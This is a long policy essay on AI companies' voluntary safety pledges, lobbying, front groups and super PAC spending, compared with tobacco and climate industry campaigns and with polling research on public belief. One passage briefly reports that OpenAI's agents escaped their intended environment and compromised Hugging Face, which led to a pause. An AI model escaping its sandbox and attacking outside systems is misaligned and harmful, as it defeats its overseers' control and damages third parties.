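At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific pledge. Each would publish a safety framework setting out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies chose the levels themselves, and nobody could penalize a company for ignoring its own.

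Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. It promised regular reports on risk instead. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first announce any adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm.

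Anthropic's and OpenAI's argument about rivals is reasonable, and a framework that nobody could revise would tie companies to guesses made in 2023. But competition was already fierce when the two companies made these promises, and a promise to pause matters most when a rival doesn't pause. Both companies also made the changes on their own authority.

Companies do sometimes stop without an outside rule. OpenAI paused in August 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

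### Safety work as a substitute for law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use safety technology to influence the law. Some techniques can help a company avoid existing rules. A company that trains a model on artificial data, or on data that never leaves users' phones, can argue that privacy law doesn't apply. Other techniques can change which rules governments write. When companies develop the tests for dangerous abilities and the methods of alignment, regulators may come to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. Yew and Judge's argument is about how safety work benefits companies, so it can hold even if the engineers are sincere.

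In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that private standards should have a large role because government agencies adapt too slowly and laws aimed at particular models go out of date quickly. He proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI companies that choose to take part. Certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball was then a fellow at several policy institutes and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI.

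Ball's plan addresses part of Yew and Judge's objection, because the government would oversee the certifiers and could presumably withdraw a licence. But companies would get valuable legal protection in return. If written broadly, it could block suits like the one from Adam Raine's parents, because OpenAI has described his conversations with ChatGPT as misuse. It could also keep private any internal documents that such suits might reveal.

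California's experience since then supports both sides. Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow one. The pledges therefore did not prevent a law and may have made it easier to write. But the law mostly holds companies to standards they write themselves, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed. Yew and Judge are right about the frameworks' effect if lawmakers would otherwise have written tougher standards of their own. Nobody can know whether they would have, though the veto of the tougher SB 1047 a year earlier makes it doubtful.

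### What companies have asked lawmakers for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign. Birhane and colleagues write that drafters, with industry taking part, weakened the code at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional.

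OpenAI has since called for much stronger measures. It proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), it asked for national and international standards with common measurements and incident reporting. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

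Some of OpenAI's leaders have meanwhile backed a different agenda. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting, but he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the fund's largest donors.

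A company can consistently want one international rule and dislike fifty different state laws. But it risks little by calling for a treaty when none is near, whereas a state bill could bind it within a year. Its position on the bills closest to passing is therefore better evidence of what it wants than its position on distant proposals. By that measure, Anthropic's record on state safety bills is more favourable to regulation than OpenAI's.

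### Proposed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe such limits as a way to preserve human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

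OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If that probability rose to one in two, the loss would fall to about 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Lower perplexity is better, so progress appears as a falling curve.

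Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which companies rarely do. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Companies could also game it, and a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, the second stage.

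Kaplan's objection is sound, whatever interest Anthropic has in the choice of measure. Cigarette makers designed light brands around the smoking machine, and AI companies would have a similar incentive to design models around a limit on loss. Caputo had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws relied too heavily on pretraining while companies were finding other ways to improve their models. Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits now looks wrong, since both companies' curves are still falling, but a limit that ignores the other methods would still miss much of the progress. Pachocki's original proposal allowed for other measurements alongside loss.

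The larger gap is in enforcement. OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Companies may be unable to fill this gap by themselves. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another, and Ball warns that even sharing safety information could violate that law. A limit with real penalties would probably need government backing.

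### From pledge to constraint

A pledge constrains a company if outsiders can check whether the company keeps it, if breaking it costs more than keeping it, and if the company can't change it alone. Few of the pledges so far have had all three features:

| Pledge | Who checks | Penalty | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarette code, 1964 | An administrator hired by the industry | Fines of up to $100,000 | The cigarette companies |
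| Responsible Care, 1990s | Each company checks itself | Expulsion, never used | The trade association |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The institute, with the regulator behind it | Shutdown by the regulator | The institute, but not a single operator |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody | None | Each company |
| Safety frameworks under SB 53 | The state | Up to $1 million per violation | Each company, if it publishes its reasons |
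| OpenAI's proposed limits, 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The cigarette code had an administrator and large fines, but the companies that would have paid the fines were able to abolish them. SB 53 has a milder version of the same weakness. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can rewrite the framework first. Publishing its reasons for the change exposes the company to criticism, which is a real but small deterrent compared with the value of releasing a model on time. Nuclear operators need the regulator's approval to change the safety limits in their licences.

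Outside checks are also hard to arrange while the company controls access. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, which the Saranac Laboratory could not do when it worked for the asbestos companies. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they can't see. A government inspector could see the same evidence, keep it secret from rivals and have the power to act on it.

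*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to go further by placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. That would be a much better check than reading a company's public documents, as Wang and colleagues had to do. But the plan is itself a voluntary pledge, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it disliked the reports.

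## Speaking through groups that hide who pays

A company makes a safety pledge in its own name, but it can also pay another organisation to make its case, so that the public hears the argument from someone who seems to have nothing to gain. A front group is an organisation that claims to be independent while hiding that a company with an interest pays for it or directs it. The Tobacco Institute misled people for decades, but it was not a front group, because it was openly a trade association and journalists who called it knew that cigarette companies funded it. A university centre that claims independence but lists its corporate donors is not one either, because readers can take the funding into account.

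A sponsor can be more or less hidden. Its name may appear in a government register that hardly anyone reads but not in a group's widely read leaflet. A practical test is whether the people the group approaches would learn who funds it before they decide whether to trust it.

### Tobacco and climate coalitions

The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Philip Morris paid to create, is one of the clearest examples. In January 1993 the EPA classed passive smoking as a known cause of cancer. The next month Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris vice-president, wrote to the head of its American cigarette business that "our overriding objective is to discredit the EPA report". A cigarette maker was badly placed to do that in its own name, so the company hired the public relations firm APCO, which designed a national coalition to campaign against "junk science" in general. The coalition went public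 late that year, with Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, as its chairman.

APCO wanted tobacco to be one topic among many. In a 1994 memo about taking the idea to Europe, its staff suggested linking cigarettes with more "politically correct" products and raising doubts about research on global warming, nuclear waste and biotechnology. The coalition also took money from other industries, and presented itself as a group of scientists, academics and business people who wanted better science in government. Using Philip Morris's files, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz concluded in 2001 that the "sound science" movement had come from executives and lawyers, not from the scientific profession. Few people who saw Carruthers quoted in a newspaper could have known that a cigarette company had started the group.

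The Global Climate Coalition is a less clear case, though critics often call it a front group. Oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations formed it in 1989, and it lobbied against binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions until 2002. The coalition described itself as a business organisation and its main members were known, although its name could pass for an environmental charity's.

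The coalition did mislead people about the science. In the early 1990s it told lawmakers and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was "not well understood". In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft primer that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". They also rebutted sceptical scientists' arguments, but the coalition's operating committee asked them to leave that part out. The documents came to light in a lawsuit, and the *New York Times* reported them in 2009. William O'Keefe, a former leader of the coalition, told the newspaper that the leadership hadn't known of any gap between its campaign and its advisers' views.

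Because the members were known, outsiders could press them to leave, which would not have been possible with companies that funded a group secretly. BP left the coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, and each departure made news. The two campaigns also overlapped. Steven Milloy, who by then ran the sound science coalition, helped write the American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

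The closest match among AI companies grew out of a California dispute over children's use of chatbots. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's access to companion chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored it. Each organisation then planned its own ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's included new bans.

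On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to identify young users, protect them from emotional manipulation and targeted advertising, and undergo annual independent safety audits. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said Common Sense Media's credibility with parents and lawmakers was a large part of the appeal. He spoke of earning a "societal license to be able to operate".

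LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two other child safety groups objected that the Act defined harm to children as "severe harms", which left out the emotional distress a companion chatbot might cause. They also feared that lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote to strengthen it later. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. Common Sense Media replied to the critics that the Act would be the most comprehensive law of its kind in the country.

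Up to this point OpenAI was campaigning in the open, whatever the merits of the Act. The complaint about a front group concerns the coalition that promoted it. The San Francisco Standard broke that story on 1 April, and Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, a blog post for a seller of privacy software, gives the fullest summary of its findings:

- Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition on 8 January, and OpenAI supplied all of its money.
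- In February the coalition's emails to child safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer.
- By March the campaign had turned from the ballot to the state legislature, and its emails asked groups to endorse general principles on child safety. The small print had gone.
- When the coalition launched on 17 March, neither its homepage nor its list of members mentioned OpenAI. Two of the 14 listed organisations resigned after learning who was behind it, and a third first heard of the connection from the Standard's reporter.

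The coalition's emails also named state legislators' offices as collaborators, but the legislators told the Standard that they hadn't spoken to the coalition about any bill. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* carries a local television station's account that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the group had existed without OpenAI. One charity leader, who did not want to be named, told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, declined to join after learning of OpenAI's role.

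Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* puts OpenAI's pledge to promote the Act at $10 million and reports that the company did not reply to a request for comment. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it had announced its support for the Act in January, and that anyone could have found its sponsorship of the committee in a form it filed with the state that month. The form, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), gave the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety".

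But a small charity that receives an email about protecting children has no particular reason to search a state register. According to the Standard, the coalition hid its sponsor from the people whose names it wanted and presented itself as a community effort, so it meets the definition. The case is milder than Philip Morris's, because a reporter could trace the money within about two weeks of the launch, while the tobacco papers took years to come out.

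Some of the coverage goes too far. The title *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* (Wilkins) suggests that OpenAI was paying for the charities' own work, when it was paying for the coalition that approached them. Gizmodo and Zukas also point out that Sam Altman has a role in a separate company that sells age verification, which the Act would make more valuable. That is a conflict of interest, but the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gave OpenAI a more obvious motive.

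In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 1119, a chatbot bill whose sponsors included Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill Newsom had vetoed. The company signed the letter in its own name, and it could have done the same with the coalition's emails.

### Super PACs on both sides

Most of the AI industry's political money moves through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Two rival networks formed in 2025, and each has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, a Reuters article by Rozen (2026), and Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, trace most of the money:

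| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and states free to pass their own laws |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
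| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Must it name its donors? | Yes | Its super PACs must, but the non-profit that supplies them need not |

Koltai gives a higher total for Leading the Future's donors, $125 million, which may include money they had only promised.

Leading the Future doesn't fit the definition of a front group well, since its main donors are on public record and it openly seeks lighter rules. Its advertisements are less open about its aims. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks and found that they often didn't mention AI. Think Big told Democrats in Utah that its candidate had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while American Mission promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's arms did the same in Texas, where one backed a Republican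 and the other a Democrat.

A voter who saw one of these advertisements would learn the name of the committee that paid for it, but would have to look up who funded the committee. The advertisement would also give no hint that the sponsor chose the candidate for their likely votes on AI. This is legal and common in American politics, and the cryptocurrency industry did much the same in 2024, but it means that AI money is paying for campaign arguments that leave out AI.

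Leading the Future has also made it harder to follow its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. If the companies passed the money on, the public could see who gave it but not who finally received it.

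Public First has the opposite gap. The non-profit at its centre, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, and according to Koltai's figures it passed about $24 million to the network's three super PACs. Anthropic announced its support, but Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave its money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. If that condition covers the whole $40 million, the $24 million came from donors whom the public may not be able to identify. The condition also limits campaigning less than it seems to, because the non-profit can pay its other bills with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donations on campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First.

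Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. The centre, which campaigns for limits on election spending, treats donors on both sides as one industry buying influence. That describes the money fairly, but it obscures that the two sides spent much of it fighting each other.

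### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking him to comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen claimed to be a reporter for The Wire by Acutus, a news site launched the previous December. Tyler Johnston investigated the site for Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* and could find no reporter of that name connected with it. Acutus advertised "independent reporting" but had no named editors and no bylines. It had published 94 articles in under four months, some of them attacking critics of the AI industry.

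Johnston ran the articles through an AI-writing detector, which marked 69 percent as fully AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's own code supports the result. It includes a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for background that the AI should use. The public database behind the site also records an automated review of each article. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles even though the overall verdict in their reviews was that they needed revision.

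Acutus claims to be independent and hides who runs it, so its operator remains uncertain. Model Republic reports links to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future, but its headline claims only that the super PAC "appears to be" funding the site. Johnston also founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so he is an interested party. Targeted Victory's involvement would not prove that Leading the Future ordered the work, let alone that OpenAI knew about it. A contract or an invoice could settle the matter.

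If the link is real, the site would be the closest AI equivalent of Philip Morris's coalition, and much cheaper to run. APCO had to recruit a former governor and real scientists, who could have asked awkward questions or resigned, but a site with automatically generated articles doesn't need such recruits.

### Brockman's second donation

During 2026 OpenAI's leaders increasingly called for federal safety rules, while Leading the Future spent money on candidates who opposed them. Rozen's Reuters article of 21 October compared the two. Brockman was one of six technology executives who signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump, promising to work with independent auditors. Leading the Future, which he had helped to fund, opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails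 Alliance, a rival political group, accused some industry leaders of giving only "lip service" to regulation because they knew what the public wanted.

OpenAI said the Brockmans had given the money personally. Brockman's spokesperson would not comment, though Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, did not address the donation and said the group wanted a strong and responsible national framework. OpenAI and Leading the Future both prefer national rules to a patchwork of state ones, but they differ over how strict those rules should be. Several of the group's candidates had campaigned against "heavy-handed" regulation.

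By then Brockman had already stopped giving. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the couple in early 2026. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become. Ten days earlier OpenAI had published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. The public learned of his decision only on 30 September, when the *New York Times* reported it.

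OpenAI's employees seem to have had a lot to do with this. Some had criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them pledged more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI staff were giving to the same side as their main competitor. Brockman may have had other reasons, and Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. But his staff could object only because election law required the donation to be disclosed under his name. Known members had left the Global Climate Coalition under similar pressure. The charities in the child safety coalition had no chance to object until a newspaper told them who was paying.

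### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), published two days after the vote. Later filings may change the total a little.

More than a quarter of that spending went to a single primary for a Democratic seat in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters wanted lighter rules.

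After that both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Donors also have a simpler reason to spend on safe seats, since the money can earn the gratitude of someone certain to be in Congress even if it can't change the result.

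Leading the Future made its biggest bet in a competitive South Carolina race, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, though Republicans did badly nationwide. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

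## What these campaigns did to public belief

It is harder to tell whether a company changed what people believe about its product than whether the candidates backed by AI super PACs won their elections. The company's internal memos show only what it hoped for. Cigarettes are the best case to examine because pollsters began asking Americans about smoking and lung cancer just as the industry began its campaign.

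### Polls on smoking and lung cancer

In January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, Gallup asked Americans whether they thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. It repeated the question for decades, and Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*, collected the answers. These are some of them, in percent:

| Gallup poll | Yes | No | No opinion |
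| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1954 | 39 | 29 | 27 |
| July 1958 | 44 | 30 | 26 |
| June 1961 | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| July 1963 | 53 | 22 | 25 |
| March 1964 | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| July 1969 | 67 | 12 | 17 |
| April 1972 | 71 | 13 | 16 |
| August 1977 | 81 | 11 | 9 |
| July 1990 | 94 | 3 | 2 |

In January 1954, 82 percent of people told Gallup that they had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, and by June the figure was 90 percent. But many of them weren't convinced. Belief that smoking causes lung cancer reached 50 percent in the summer of 1957, after the American Cancer Society published a report and 77 percent of the public had heard about it. Belief then stayed between 44 and 55 percent in every Gallup poll until the summer of 1963. Two months after the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, it was 62 percent.

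A six-year stall is roughly what the cigarette companies were hoping for, but the polls can't show that their campaign caused it. Gallup would have found 50 percent in 1961 whether the campaign had lowered belief by ten points or had no effect, and there is no poll of an America without the campaign to compare that with. Smokers also had their own reasons to reject bad news about a habit they enjoyed, and many people are slow to accept a new medical finding about something familiar.

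Other influences were pushing belief up during the same decades. Blizzard, in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, lists the main ones alongside Gallup's figures, including the 1964 report, the 1965 law on warning labels and the end of cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1971. The polls measure only the combined effect of these influences and the industry's campaigns. Canada, where belief rose from 38 percent in 1954 to 54 percent in 1963, doesn't help as a comparison, because Canadians saw much of the same media and tobacco companies sold to them too.

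Some poll answers suggest that part of the public accepted the industry's position. In 1974, ten years after the Surgeon General's report, a Harris poll asked whether cigarettes can give people lung cancer or whether "this claim has not been proven". Nineteen percent chose the second answer, and 20 percent did in 1975. But people could have reached that view without the industry's influence.

The industry was less successful with passive smoking. After Philip Morris launched its sound science coalition, the share of Americans who thought other people's smoke was very harmful rose from 36 percent in March 1994 to 55 percent in June 1997. The coalition may still have slowed regulators, who were a more important target than the public.

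Smoking also didn't decline quickly as more people came to believe it was dangerous. According to Blizzard, the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40 and 45 percent from 1944 to 1972, by which time seven in ten accepted the link with lung cancer.

### Common knowledge as a legal defence

Cigarette companies had a financial interest in showing that their campaign had failed, because a sick smoker would find it hard to claim he had been deceived if the public had always known that smoking was dangerous. Callard (2015) describes how companies used this "common knowledge" defence successfully for years, hiring professional historians to collect old news stories as proof that everyone knew. But in 1969 the cigarette executive Joseph Cullman had told Congress that there was no clinical proof that smoking caused disease, so a company that took both positions was arguing that the public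 should have believed its critics instead.

Duch, who collected the Gallup figures, was an expert witness for the tobacco companies when Quebec smokers sued them. He told the court that by the mid-1960s people believed smoking may cause cancer. The judge, Brian Riordan, accepted the figures but thought people knew enough about a dangerous product only if they believed it was highly likely to cause the disease. Christian Bourque, a pollster testifying for the smokers, found in the companies' private surveys that even in 1990 one smoker in five did not clearly understand that smoking was dangerous for everyone. Riordan concluded that Quebecers knew about the risk of disease by 1980, and in 2015 he ordered the companies to pay more than C$15 billion.

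### Viscusi and Slovic

The economist Kip Viscusi went further than the historians, arguing that smokers know the risk and even overestimate it. His best-known evidence is a 1985 telephone survey that asked more than 3,000 people aged 16 and over how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoke. The average answer was 43, while public health authorities put the figure between 6 and 13. Smokers' answers were only a few points lower than non-smokers'. In later surveys, people thought that smoking would kill 50 to 54 of every 100 smokers, through lung cancer or another illness, against a scientific estimate of 18 to 36. Viscusi concluded that people weigh the danger against the pleasure and make an informed choice.

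Viscusi gave these figures as a witness for the companies in the federal racketeering case. *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi* (2005) explains where they came from. Law firms had commissioned the 1985 survey "In Anticipation of Litigation", and Viscusi found it in a file drawer that lawyers at Jones Day showed him. The industry paid him to check the results, then let him use them for his own research with "no strings attached". It also paid for two of the three later surveys. By his own account, he had testified for the same companies at eight trials and had earned just under $85,000 so far for his work on this one.

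Viscusi didn't reliably side with industry. He had worked for Ralph Nader as a young man, and in the 1980s he wrote the report that persuaded the Reagan administration to require labels on dangerous chemicals at work. He said he had testified for plaintiffs in most of his cases. More importantly, other surveys produced similar numbers, so the industry's money doesn't explain the high estimates. In 1991 he ran his own survey in North Carolina without that money, and the average answer was 38. An Annenberg survey of people aged 14 to 22 produced an average of about 56.

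Paul Slovic, whose work on dread and unfamiliarity had shaped the whole field, objected to what Viscusi made of these numbers. In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?* (Slovic, 1998), he gave four reasons why a person can give a high number and still misjudge the risk:

- The question covers how likely the disease is, but not how bad it is. Slovic had seen no evidence that young people know what dying of lung cancer is like.
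- It concerns 100 other smokers, and people tend to think that they are safer than others in the same position.
- Smokers do the damage one cigarette at a time, and many think the early ones are harmless.
- Young smokers expect to stop before they come to harm, and underestimate how hard that will be.

Slovic tested the third point on high school students in a small town in Oregon. Almost all, smokers included, agreed that a pack a day would eventually harm a person's health. But about a third of the 50 heavier smokers thought there was "really no risk at all" in the first few years, and about 40 percent thought the next cigarette would probably do no harm. Non-smokers were much less likely to agree with either statement. The sample is small and comes from one town, but a 1989 national survey found a similar difference. In it, 21 percent of teenage smokers thought it was safe to smoke for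 only a year or two, compared with 3 percent of teenagers who had never smoked.

His evidence on addiction is stronger. In a long-running University of Michigan study, 32 percent of high school seniors who smoked at least a pack a day expected to quit within five years. Five to six years later, 13 percent of these pack-a-day smokers had quit and 72 percent were still smoking at least a pack a day.

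Viscusi answered that nearly everybody understands that smoking is hard to give up. That may be true and still not help a teenager who expects to be an exception. *Are Smokers Adequately Informed* (Cummings, Hastrup and colleagues, 2004) similarly reports that most people recognize the major health risks but don't necessarily believe that those risks apply to them. People's knowledge of the illnesses was also patchy. *Public understanding of the illnesses caused by cigarette smoking*, which Slovic co-wrote, describes a survey of 776 Americans in which lung cancer was the only illness that a clear majority could name. About half named emphysema, and far fewer named any heart disease. Respondents also overestimated how long lung cancer patients live.

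People's estimates of smoking risk changed with the way the question was asked. A second Annenberg survey asked how many of 100 lifelong smokers would die of lung cancer, and the typical answer was about 55. Two questions later, interviewers reminded people that all 100 would die of something and asked them to divide the deaths among car accidents, heart disease, stroke, lung cancer and everything else. The average for lung cancer fell to 26. Viscusi objected that lung cancer always came fourth on the list, so some people had assigned most of the 100 deaths before they reached it. The objection is fair, and 26 is still twice the highest scientific estimate. But an estimate that halves within a few minutes was probably a rough way of answering "a lot", rather than a figure anyone had considered before smoking.

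Slovic also took part in the lawsuits. *The Defence vs. Justice Riordan* (2014), a blog post on the Quebec trial, reports that the smokers' lawyers hired him to rebut Viscusi, as he had been hired to do in the American racketeering case. In Quebec, Viscusi called Slovic's methods "trickery". Both men's views were public long before that trial, so the lawyers probably chose them for those views.

Although the two men disagreed, their findings are compatible. By 1985, Americans did not think cigarettes were safe, despite the industry's campaign. But many young smokers underestimated addiction, which the companies kept denying until 1997, and still thought they could quit in time. Neither man's surveys cover the 1950s, when half the country was unconvinced of the danger and the campaign was most likely to have mattered.

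### Experiments on doubt

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of doubt by showing it to some people and not to others. The psychologist Derek Koehler did this for balanced news reporting in "Can Journalistic 'False Balance' Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?" (2016). He used the views of a panel of economists who nearly all agreed on some policy questions and were split on others. Every participant saw how many economists took each side, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side, as in a newspaper story. Despite having the full count, those who read the comments thought the economists agreed less overall than the other participants did, and they were worse at telling the settled questions from the open ones. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough on the settled questions to guide government policy.

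Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen surveyed about 1,000 Americans for "Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy" (2014), varying how much scientists appeared to agree about an environmental problem. Even a small minority of dissenters lowered support for regulation. If that holds more widely, a producer needs only a few credible dissenters to weaken support, without winning the scientific argument or even splitting the field. The American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan to recruit five new scientists would have supplied them.

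"Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change" (2017), by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, has the clearest numbers. They asked 2,167 Americans online what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, showed them some material and asked again. The accurate material was a statement that 97 percent agree, and the misleading material was a real petition rejecting the idea, which its organizers say more than 31,000 American scientists have signed.

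| What participants saw | Change in their estimate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The 97 percent message | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97 percent message, then the petition | About 0 |
| The 97 percent message with a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97 percent message with a detailed warning, then the petition | +13 |

Without a warning beforehand, the petition wiped out the whole effect of the accurate message. A general warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public about how far scientists agree preserved about a third of the effect. A more detailed warning preserved about two-thirds by adding facts about the petition, such as that fewer than 1 percent of the signatories had a background in climate science. Public health officials could have tried something similar in 1954 if they had known what the cigarette companies were planning.

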